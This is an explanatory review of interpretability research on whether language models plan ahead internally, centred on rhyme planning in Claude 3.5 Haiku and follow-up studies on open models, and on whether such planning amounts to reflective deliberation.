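# Internal planning in neural networks and whether it amounts to reflection

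## What internal planning is and how it is tested

Internal planning occurs when a neural network represents a later output or move before producing it, and that representation shapes the steps in between, without the network writing the plan down. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku replied with a rhyming line that ended in "rabbit". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the model already represented "rabbit" internally before it wrote the first word of that line.

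Whether internal planning amounts to reflection matters for reflective-endorsement theories, which hold that an agent's real values are those it accepts after assessing them by standards it holds. If a network can assess things without putting the assessment into words, its written reasoning is an incomplete record of its reflection, and a system that writes nothing might still reflect. Neither conclusion follows if all the network does internally is choose a rhyme.

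### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token enters the network as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. The numbers the network computes at a given layer and token position are its activations there. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

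Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two working parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information within each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe both as writing to a running total, the residual stream. The total after layer $\ell$ is

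$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total once attention has added its share. A direction or component in these activations that stands for a recognisable concept, such as "rabbit", is a feature. Barez and colleagues ask for two things before they grant the name: the activation has to predict the presence of the concept, and changing it has to change the model's behaviour accordingly.

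Attention lets the network read what it computed at earlier tokens, but not later ones. At the ninth token, for example, it can use what it computed at the first eight. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes every position as both predicting the next token and preparing the state that later positions will read.

A network might gain from preparing for tokens it does not yet have to predict, because later positions in a text read from earlier ones. Training computes a penalty, the loss, at every position and adjusts the network's weights to lower the sum. An adjustment that lowers the loss at the ninth position can therefore change what the network computes at the fourth. For example, a model that has worked out the likely rhymes by the end of a poem's first line will do better at predicting the last word of the second.

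Ordinary training puts less pressure on a network to plan than it might seem, because the network sees the real text up to each position, whatever it would have written itself. If the text reads "an accountant" and the model would have written "a", the training text still supplies "an", and the model predicts "accountant" without having to continue from its mistake. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, offer this as one reason why planning may be slow to appear, and suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan. The task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared strings from an artificial grammar with path-finding puzzles. On the grammar, the computation before the first output carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while on the puzzles it carried a good deal about much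 later tokens.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is known as a chain of thought. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls planning explicit when the plan is part of the output and implicit when it exists only in the activations. Implicit planning does not require language. A policy network that plays a board game takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move, and it may also represent moves further ahead.

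### Planning, lookahead and search

A planning representation is a set of activations that encodes a later output or move before the network produces it. In Maar and colleagues' terms, forward planning is forming such a representation, and backward planning is using it to choose the steps that lead to the planned outcome.

A model can easily plan forward without planning backward. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word, "is", would be the same whatever the capital was called. In contrast, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", where the choice of "an" depends on a noun the model has not yet written. If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an",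 the model is planning both forward and backward.

The alternative to planning is improvisation, in which the model writes most of the line and then picks a word that fits the rhyme. Both can produce the same couplet, so the output alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) test for the difference in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. A feature counts as planning if it points towards a particular later token and if suppressing it early on has three effects: the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token no longer appears.

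Lookahead means using information about future moves or states to choose the present one, while search means generating several possible futures, evaluating them and using the evaluations to choose among them. In chess, a player who gives up a knight because she sees that the recapture will open a file for her rook has looked ahead along a single line. If she also works through two other moves, judges the three resulting positions and plays towards the best, she has searched. A network could look ahead without searching, for instance by having learned that a certain arrangement of pieces usually calls for a certain follow-up.

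Search does not evaluate the aims it serves. A conventional chess program compares many positions, but no part of that computation assesses whether winning is worthwhile. Evaluative deliberation, in the sense philosophers would want here, means weighing options or motives by their worth to decide what to do or what to value. Chess search does something like weighing options, but by a standard that somebody else set. Reflective endorsement concerns the motives and aims themselves.

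So there are four questions to put to any system:

1. Does it represent a future outcome early?
2. Does that representation change the steps on the way?
3. Does the system compare alternatives by their worth?
4. Does it assess its own aims?

Each of these questions needs its own evidence, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. Reading the activations may be enough to answer the first, but the second needs an experiment that changes them. To answer the third, a researcher would have to find more than one candidate inside the network, find something that tracks how good each candidate is, and show that altering this quantity alters the choice. The fourth would require evidence that the system represents an aim as its own, has a standard to compare it against, and could keep or drop the aim depending on the comparison.

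### Reading activations and changing them

In the accountant sentence, a researcher wants to know whether the model represents "accountant" at the word "is", and whether that representation influences the "an" that follows.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information out of activations. The researcher runs several hundred sentences about accountants, architects, pilots and bakers through the model, records the activations at the word "is", and trains the probe to identify the profession from them. If the probe succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain that information.

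Activation patching goes further and swaps activations between two runs. The researcher runs "Someone who flies aeroplanes is", which leads to "a pilot", and copies the activations at "is" into the accountant run at the same place. If the model now writes "a", something in what she copied bears on the article. (In the last few layers this would prove little, since the activations there already contain the choice between "a" and "an". The interesting case is an effect from earlier layers, or from the profession features alone.)

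Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations. A common recipe is to average the activations over many pilot sentences and over many accountant sentences, and to add the difference between the averages:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{pilot}} - \bar{h}_{\text{accountant}}).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength; Maar and colleagues used 1.5.

In an ablation, the researcher finds the features for "accountant" and removes them by setting them to zero or to an average value, the two options that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists. If the model then writes "a" instead of "an", it was relying on those features. Hanna and Ameisen ran this experiment on Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Setting the planning features to zero made the models worse at sentences that need "an" but barely affected those that need "a", presumably because models write "a" by default.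 They also multiplied the features by five in sentences where a model had wrongly written "a", which made "an" much more likely.

Probes are much easier to use than the other methods, but their results alone do not settle whether a model plans. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) define planning as decodability, meaning that a model plans at a given scale if its activations contain readable information about text of that scale before the text exists. Using a small Llama model's activations at a paragraph break, they could reconstruct the next paragraph about as well as a model that had seen the paragraph's first five tokens. But they acknowledge that a powerful enough probe may infer a plan from correlations when the network has none, and that a failed probe does not show that there was no plan.

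Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the first problem with a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its tokens far into the future, but nobody would say the model was planning. A network also doesn't use everything it encodes. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can carry linguistic properties that the network doesn't need for its task.

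*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of planning. It compares probing and patching on rhyming couplets in fourteen open models from the Qwen3, Google Gemma-3 and Meta Llama-3 families. The paper tests whether probes can read the coming rhyme word from the activations at the newline that ends the first line. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better there than at the first word of the second line, so the activations at the newline held some information about the rhyme.

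They then took a first line ending in "fright", patched in the newline activations from a version ending in "fear", and checked which of the two words the new line rhymed with. With every layer patched at once, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 67 per cent of completions, while none of the other thirteen models got above 7 per cent. Patching the rhyme word itself did change the rhyme in big models where patching the newline had failed, in 76 per cent of completions for Qwen3-32B and 75 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. Both models had readable information about the rhyme at the line break, but the patching results suggest that they did not use it and instead went back to the word "fright" when producing the rhyme. The percentages are rough, since each rests on five pairs of prompts with twenty completions apiece, but the gap between 67 and 7 per cent is far too wide to be explained by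 the small sample.

Interventions have their own weaknesses. *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in this field, notes that activation patching relies on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated, such as that the patch does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant. Ma and Rui raise the same doubt about their own positive result, since the newline activations in Gemma-3-27B might matter only when an experimenter has replaced them with activations from elsewhere. In steering, the added vector may shift several features at once, and Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works for one model or task may fail on another. A successful intervention is good evidence of causal influence, but it does not show how the mechanism works.

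### Breadcrumbs and pre-caching

By 2024, researchers knew they could partly predict a model's later tokens from its current activations, but this left open why the activations contained that information. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations. Under pre-caching, the network computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too. For example, a model reading "The judge entered and" might represent a courtroom because that helps predict the next word. The same feature would help predict "jury" twenty words later, even though it wasn't computed for that purpose.

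The mathematics of training gives a way to tell the two apart. Write $\ell_j$ for the expected loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ for the weights as the network uses them at position $i$. The total adjustment is then

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ reward computation that helps immediately. Those with $j > i$ reward computation at position $i$ for helping later, and only these terms push the model towards pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained a model without them, which they called myopic training, and measured how much worse it performed. If breadcrumbs are the full explanation, it should perform hardly any worse.

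The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. The network read a sequence of random numbers. At some positions the right answer was the current number, and at others it was a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers. Computing the sine for the current number doesn't help with the current answer, but the next ten positions may need it. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to compute each sine as the number came in and store it. When the sum was required 30 per cent of the time, its scaled loss was 0.003. The myopic version's loss was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. This suggests that transformers can pre-cache when there is no other good way to do the task.

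Ordinary English required much less planning. On GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, myopic training raised the loss from 3.28 to 3.40, whereas a model that could not read earlier positions scored 5.33. Nearly all of GPT-2's gain from its own past computation therefore came from breadcrumbs. In Pythia, a second family of models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion weights, the largest size tested. These models are very small by present standards, so the trend probably matters more now than the GPT-2 figure.

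Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, added a third explanation. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful at one position will also appear at others where it is not. They also trained tiny models on children's stories. Myopic training made these models much worse, with a loss of 3.29 against 2.53 for ordinary training, though they still learned simple syntax. Google's Gemma 2 was too expensive to retrain, so they estimated how much each of its features affected later predictions compared with the very next one. They then tested whether the features with the most delayed effects also best revealed the next few tokens. The correlation was negative, which Rofin and colleagues count as strong evidence that lookahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs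 rather than implicit planning.

That seems right for lookahead of a few tokens in general text. But a representation could be both a breadcrumb and part of a plan. When a model at the end of the carrot line predicts the first word of the next line, a good guess at the rhyme can help, because people who write couplets often have the rhyme in mind when they begin a line. The representation of "rabbit" would then help with the very next prediction, so even a myopic model could learn it. By the definitions of Wu and colleagues, it would be a breadcrumb. It could also pass every test for forward and backward planning, because those tests measure how the representation affects the words that follow, not how training produced it.

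## How Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers who studied the carrot couplet found that an important part of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation behind "rabbit" took place at the line break, before the second line. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, they had set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes. They had guessed that two paths would meet at the end of the second line, one favouring words that rhyme with "grab it" and the other favouring words that make sense after a carrot.

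Researchers found this with an attribution graph, a map of how the parts of a network combine to produce a particular word. The graph is several steps removed from the network, so the strength of the finding depends partly on how the graph is made.

### How an attribution graph is made

Individual neurons are poor units for tracing a computation because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore worked with a replacement model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, replaces the MLP blocks. The transcoder has 30 million features, and its training penalises having many of them active at once.

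Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, give the equations. At each layer $\ell$ the transcoder reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ and computes the feature activations $a^\ell$. It then estimates the output of the MLP block, $\hat{y}^\ell$, from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

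The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ determines what each feature responds to, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ determines what it contributes to each later layer, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. On average, about 235 of the Haiku transcoder's 30 million features were active at each token. A researcher works out what a feature stands for by reading the passages in which it is most active, then gives it a label such as "rabbit".

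The transcoder reproduces the MLP blocks imperfectly, with a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent on Haiku. For each prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which contain whatever the features missed. They also fix the attention patterns, meaning how much each token position reads from each earlier one, to those of the real model. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the real one on that prompt, although it may compute that output differently.

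Fixing the attention patterns also means that the direct effects of features on one another simply add up. The effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The attribution graph shows these effects as arrows that lead from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the word that the model writes.

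Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes the parts that contribute little to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand, such as by putting all the features for Texas together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step but found no method that was good enough.

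The finished graph is a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers strengthen or weaken a group of features in the real Claude 3.5 Haiku and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They finalize the labels and groups before they measure the results. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and in the graph the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the real model wrote "Sacramento".

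### From "it" to "rabbit"

The researchers prompted the model with "A rhyming couplet" and the line about the carrot. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" by taking its most likely token at every step. The researchers then traced the graph back from "rabbit".

The path begins at "it", the last word of the first line. Features active there activate others that represent rhymes with sounds like "eet", "it" and "et". These rhyme features then activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline token that follows. Once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving", the "rabbit" features at the newline promote another group of features that make the model output "rabbit". Other features in the full graph promote parts of the word, such as the "ab" sound it shares with "grab".

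The model keeps its plan on the newline, which has no meaning of its own. Lindsey and colleagues found in several of their studies that the model stores important information on line breaks and punctuation. For instance, when a user makes a harmful request, features that represent it as harmful are often active on the newlines after the request.

The behavior described so far is forward planning. To look for backward planning, the researchers made a second graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features appeared there, and they promoted a group of features that are normally active just before phrases such as "like a". A line about a man's hunger has no obvious reason to end with "rabbit" unless it makes a comparison. The model had apparently picked the ending first and then found a way to reach it.

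### Changing the planned word

Interventions on the real model supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. When they injected a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. They drew 500 samples per experiment to estimate how likely each ending was.

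The "green" feature came from a different poem. It is an ordinary feature that is active on the word "green" in all sorts of text, even when the word is misspelt, so the feature itself doesn't mean "end the line with this word". That meaning seems to come from its position at the newline.

The researchers also applied the same intervention at each token in turn, pushing "rabbit" and "habit" down and "green" up, and measured how likely the model was to choose a different final word. The intervention made a difference only at the newline.

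*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) points out that an effect at a single position is not enough to show planning. In small open models, even randomly chosen features tended to have their effect at one position, the last token before the word in question. An intervention there can simply make a word more likely to come next, which is compatible with improvisation. The Haiku result is evidence of planning because the position where the intervention works comes a whole line before the rhyme. If the injected feature had only made "green" more likely to come next, the new line would have begun with "green". In the small models, lines mostly did begin with the word Jacopin injected at the newline, but Haiku wrote a line that led up to "green" and ended with it.

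To test whether this held beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems and injected either "rabbit" or "green" into each. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it would normally have written a line ending in "night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote of "the path of a lone white rabbit". One of the paper's lines for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as much as for the word. The sample is small, but hardly any of these lines would have ended in the injected word by chance.

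### How far the evidence reaches

There is strong evidence that the model plans both forward and backward in the carrot couplet. Most of this evidence comes from changing the real model, so it would mostly hold even if parts of the graph were wrong. It is less clear how often the model plans and how the mechanism works in detail.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The 70 per cent figure doesn't help decide between these explanations, because the researchers supplied the planned word themselves in those experiments. It shows that when a planned word is present at the newline, Haiku usually ends the line with it, but not how often Haiku puts one there. The poem is also one of the method's successes, and the researchers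 estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

The biggest gap in the explanation of the mechanism is attention. The later words of the line can depend on "rabbit" only if attention carries that information forward from the newline. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows that information moved from the newline to the position before "like", but not why the model attended to the newline. Yet this attention is presumably what makes an ordinary word feature serve as the planned end of the line.

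The transcoder may also simplify the steps. In a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for Copenhagen and Denmark seem to reinforce each other over several layers, which the cross-layer transcoder reduces to a single early step. The short path from "it" to the rhyme sound to "rabbit" could likewise be a simplified version of something longer. That path also comes from only one prompt, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, describe attribution graphs as records of a single run rather than general algorithms. When they looked at how models find a rhyme for "bent", they found features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" mixed with the proper rhyme features, and they could not tell whether the mixture was real or came from the transcoder.

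Jacopin notes that the poem study doesn't document how strongly the researchers steered the model. In this kind of experiment they often set features to a negative multiple of their normal value rather than to zero, and in another part of the same study they needed six times the normal activation to get an effect. Very strong steering could make the model do things it never does on its own, although one would expect that to produce broken text more often than a coherent line about a meadow. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the whole experiment, because both the model and the transcoder are proprietary. Tests on open models have given mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen, for instance, found forward planning of rhymes but no strong backward planning.

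### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic studied the carrot couplet again with a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a different method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that, at the newline, this model also represents a plan to end the second line with "rabbit".

A natural language autoencoder translates activations into ordinary text. It consists of two more copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be less accurate.

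At the newline after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and included possible endings for the poem, such as "For that is the habit of a rabbit". It therefore contained both "rabbit" and "habit", the two candidates that the attribution graph had revealed in Haiku.

The description alone is fairly weak evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer, like a powerful probe, may infer things that the activation does not encode. Its early training probably adds to this risk, because it first learned from summaries by another Claude model, which was instructed to list what a language model would use to predict the next part of a text. The descriptions can also be false. The one for this couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives as an example of an invented detail.

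The researchers therefore tested whether the description could be used to change the rhyme. They edited it so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the difference between the two, $\Delta$, gave a direction for steering. They added this to the activation $h$ at the newline only:

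$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

When the added vector was at least half as long as the activation itself (a strength $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more), the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". It most often used "mouse" or "house" instead, in roughly equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the edit overrode the rhyme, as the "green" edit had in Haiku.

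However, steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the newline activation with one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse", provided they used the layer where the earlier study had located the planning. This strengthens the case for Haiku, since the researchers found a plan in the same place without using a transcoder or an attribution graph. The case for Opus 4.6 is weaker, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that its plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too imprecise.

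### Whether the model compared "rabbit" with "habit"

Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku as "considering multiple alternatives". The evidence supports this if it means that the model represented two possible endings at once, but the experiments don't show that the model weighed one against the other and chose the better.

A process simpler than weighing candidate words would produce the same results. The rhyme features activate the words they are strongly connected to, including "rabbit" and "habit". Each of these makes its own word more likely, and the model writes the one with the stronger activation. If a researcher suppresses "rabbit", the model writes "habit" because it was the next strongest. Similarly, when the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the Dallas example, the model named other state capitals, but few people would conclude that it had been weighing them against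 Austin.

A model can represent an option it doesn't take without evaluating that option. *Internal Planning in Language Models* examined small models on path-finding puzzles with more than one correct route. On short puzzles, the computation before the first output contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct route the model did not take as about an unrelated decoy. On long puzzles, the ratio was 1.45. The models distinguished correct routes from irrelevant ones, but these results don't show whether they had ranked the correct routes.

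Finding that one candidate rhyme inhibits another would also not be enough to show that the model evaluates them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a small model the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the features for basketball raised the probability of "basketball" and lowered that of "football". The network did not have to assess how good either answer was for this to happen.

To show that the model compares candidates by merit, researchers would need to find a quantity that tracks how good each candidate is and is separate from the features for the words themselves. Suppose the first line had been "He saw a cigarette and had to grab it". "Habit" would now be the better ending, and the model might well switch to it, but it could do so merely because "cigarette" is associated with "habit". If the model were comparing the candidates, the quantity should be higher for "rabbit" in the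 carrot poem and for "habit" in the cigarette poem, and it should behave the same way in couplets about the moon or the rain, where the candidates are different words. Raising it for the weaker candidate, while leaving both word features alone, should then change the choice.

The strength of the "rabbit" feature may already be such a quantity, since the feature for a word that fits both the rhyme and the carrot will probably be more active than the feature for one that fits only the rhyme. To test this, researchers could collect many first lines, have the model complete each one twice, once with each candidate rhyme, and ask judges which couplet was better. If the strength of the features at the newline predicted the verdicts better than simple word association did, that would suggest that the model had some estimate of how each line would turn out. Attribution graphs are not well suited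 to finding such an estimate because they normally include only active features, so they would not show a third rhyme that the model had completely suppressed.

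## Whether other language models plan ahead

Four studies published between August 2025 and May 2026 looked for planning in open models, whose weights outside researchers can download and experiment on. Their findings seem at first to contradict one another. Maar and colleagues described implicit planning as universal and found it in models with only 1 billion weights. Nainani and colleagues tested a model about twice that size on the carrot couplet and found no planning. Ma and Rui found that one of the fourteen models they tested uses rhyme information at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Hanna and Ameisen found models that identify the rhyme early but don't build the line around it.

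The four teams changed different things inside their models, and they set different conditions for calling something a plan.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | What had to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama families, 1 to 32 billion parameters | One token's activations, shifted towards another rhyme or answer | The ending changes, and the words before it lead up to the new ending |
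| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, before and after instruction tuning | Features that point to one particular later token | That token disappears, and the words on the way to it change |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, mainly 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Features for a planned word or a rhyme sound | The ending changes, and the words before it make room for the new one |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | One token's activations, replaced with those from another poem | The rhyme changes |

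### Steering a couplet towards a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues worked with rhyme families, which are sets of words that all rhyme with one another, such as "king", "ring" and "wing". They collected 105 first lines for each of ten families, used 85 of them to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To move a couplet from family $C_1$ to family $C_2$, they averaged the activations over the lines in each family and took the difference:

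$$s_{C_1 \to C_2}^{(\ell,i)} = m\left(\frac{1}{|P_{C_2}|}\sum_{p \in P_{C_2}} x_i^{(\ell)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P_{C_1}|}\sum_{p \in P_{C_1}} x_i^{(\ell)}(p)\right).$$

Here $x_i^{(\ell)}(p)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ when the model reads line $p$, $P_C$ is the set of 85 lines for family $C$, and $m$ sets the steering strength. The researchers added the vector at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and the model then wrote the second line. They kept the layer and position that worked best, so the results show steering at its most effective.

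In all but two of the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. The two exceptions were small models that rhymed poorly even without steering. For example, after a first line that ended in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word on, well before the rhyme.

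The researchers also tested whether the middle of a line generally leads up to its ending, which one example can't show. They took the second line of a couplet the model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted its last word and the whole first line, and asked the model to supply the missing word. Nothing in the prompt now indicated that the line belonged to a couplet, so if the model still chose an "-ick" word more often than chance, the words before the gap must have pointed that way. The researchers defined chance as the average rate at which words from the other rhyme families turned up.

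Every model beat chance on this test. Lines written under steering also led back to the new rhyme at close to the normal rate. The first line's topic alone cannot explain this result. A first line about a brick house might favour certain words, and therefore certain rhymes, but steering changed the rhyme while the first line stayed the same.

### Where the model holds the rhyme

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the planned word worked only at the newline. Maar and colleagues could steer all 23 open models they tested at the last word of the first line, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

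Ma and Rui used patching and reached the same result for the larger of these models, though they did not test Gemma 2. They had first used probes to check whether the rhyme was readable at the newline. In ordinary text, a probe predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. In couplets, where the rhyme word came eight tokens after the newline on average, probes at the newline predicted it far better than such a guess.

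In the Gemma-3 family, probes predicted the rhyme better at the newline than at the first word of the second line, and the gap grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 points at 27 billion. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. Larger models therefore collect more information about the rhyme at the line break, whether or not they use it.

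Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, one layer at a time to find where the newline starts to affect the rhyme. In the early layers, replacing the activations at the last word changed the rhyme, but replacing those at the newline did not. Around layer 30, the effect at the last word fell sharply, while the effect at the newline rose to a peak of 63 per cent of completions at layer 33 (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the last word kept its influence throughout, with no shift to the newline.

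They traced the handoff to a few attention heads. A head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer, each with its own pattern of reading from earlier tokens. Patching single heads had no measurable effect, so the researchers ranked the heads by how strongly they read from the last word at the newline and patched several at once. The top three had almost no effect, but the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of completions. In a stricter version, they let through only the information that these heads had picked up from the last word. This changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of completions, or 90 per cent of the peak effect, while randomly chosen heads had no effect. The last word loses its influence around layer 30 because the heads have by then copied the rhyme to the newline.

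Patching alone cannot show that the model reads the newline in normal writing. An experiment by Maar and colleagues on the same model helps because it blocks information without inserting any. They prevented the second line from attending to the first line's last word, to the newline, or to both. The model could no longer rhyme well when both were blocked, but it still planned well with either one available. It scored highest on the missing-word test when it could read from both. So Gemma3 27B probably uses the newline as one of two sources in normal writing.

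Models may also differ in what they represent at the newline. In Haiku, the newline carried features for particular words, "rabbit" and "habit". In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that is active on words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it was regularly active on the newline after the first line but not on the newline after the second, when the rhyme is complete. This selectivity is what one would expect of a plan, but the feature represents a sound rather than a particular word. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not especially active on newlines.

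Jacopin's warning about effects at a single position is also relevant to these results. Across seven combinations of open models and transcoders, Jacopin found 247 pairs of prompts and injected words with a detectable effect, and in all of them the intervention worked only at the last token of the prompt. The Gemma results from Maar and colleagues could have the same limitation, because their prompts also end at the newline, although the effect in Gemma is on a rhyme at the end of the next line. Ma and Rui also found this effect in Gemma-3-27B when the prompts continued for a few words past the newline, and patching those later words did not change the rhyme.

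### A plan, or a sound that the model reads back

The results at the last word have a simpler explanation than planning. The activations at "wing" will represent the sound of "wing" whether or not the model is planning anything. A model that improvised could write most of the second line, attend back to "wing" near the end, and choose a word that rhymed. Steering "wing" towards "-ight" would then change the rhyme because it changes the sound the model attends to.

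Hanna and Ameisen found a very similar mechanism in Qwen-3. They collected 985 first lines of couplets and traced how models of different sizes arrived at the rhyme. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan at the start of the line. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse became active. These made the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy the "-ayed" sound forward, which led to "laid".

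Near the start of the second line, the researchers strengthened the features for an approaching line end, and most of the models then rhymed more than two words too early. Sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers weakened the same features, fewer than 20 per cent of the lines rhymed, even though the researchers had chosen couplets on which the models normally succeed.

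If a model consulted the rhyme sound only when choosing the last word of a line, steering it toward a different rhyme would leave the earlier words unchanged. Hanna and Ameisen also tested this, by weakening the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthening those for a different one. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the second line then departed from the original earlier than it did when the model, without steering, chose its words at random in proportion to their probability. In the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, steering made no more difference than this random variation.

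But the changed words may not help the model reach the new rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had built the steered line for that rhyme, it should have found the rhyme more easily there, but it did about equally well with both. When they stopped steering, the model completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. The larger models showed a slight difference in the direction expected from planning, but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that there is no strong backward planning.

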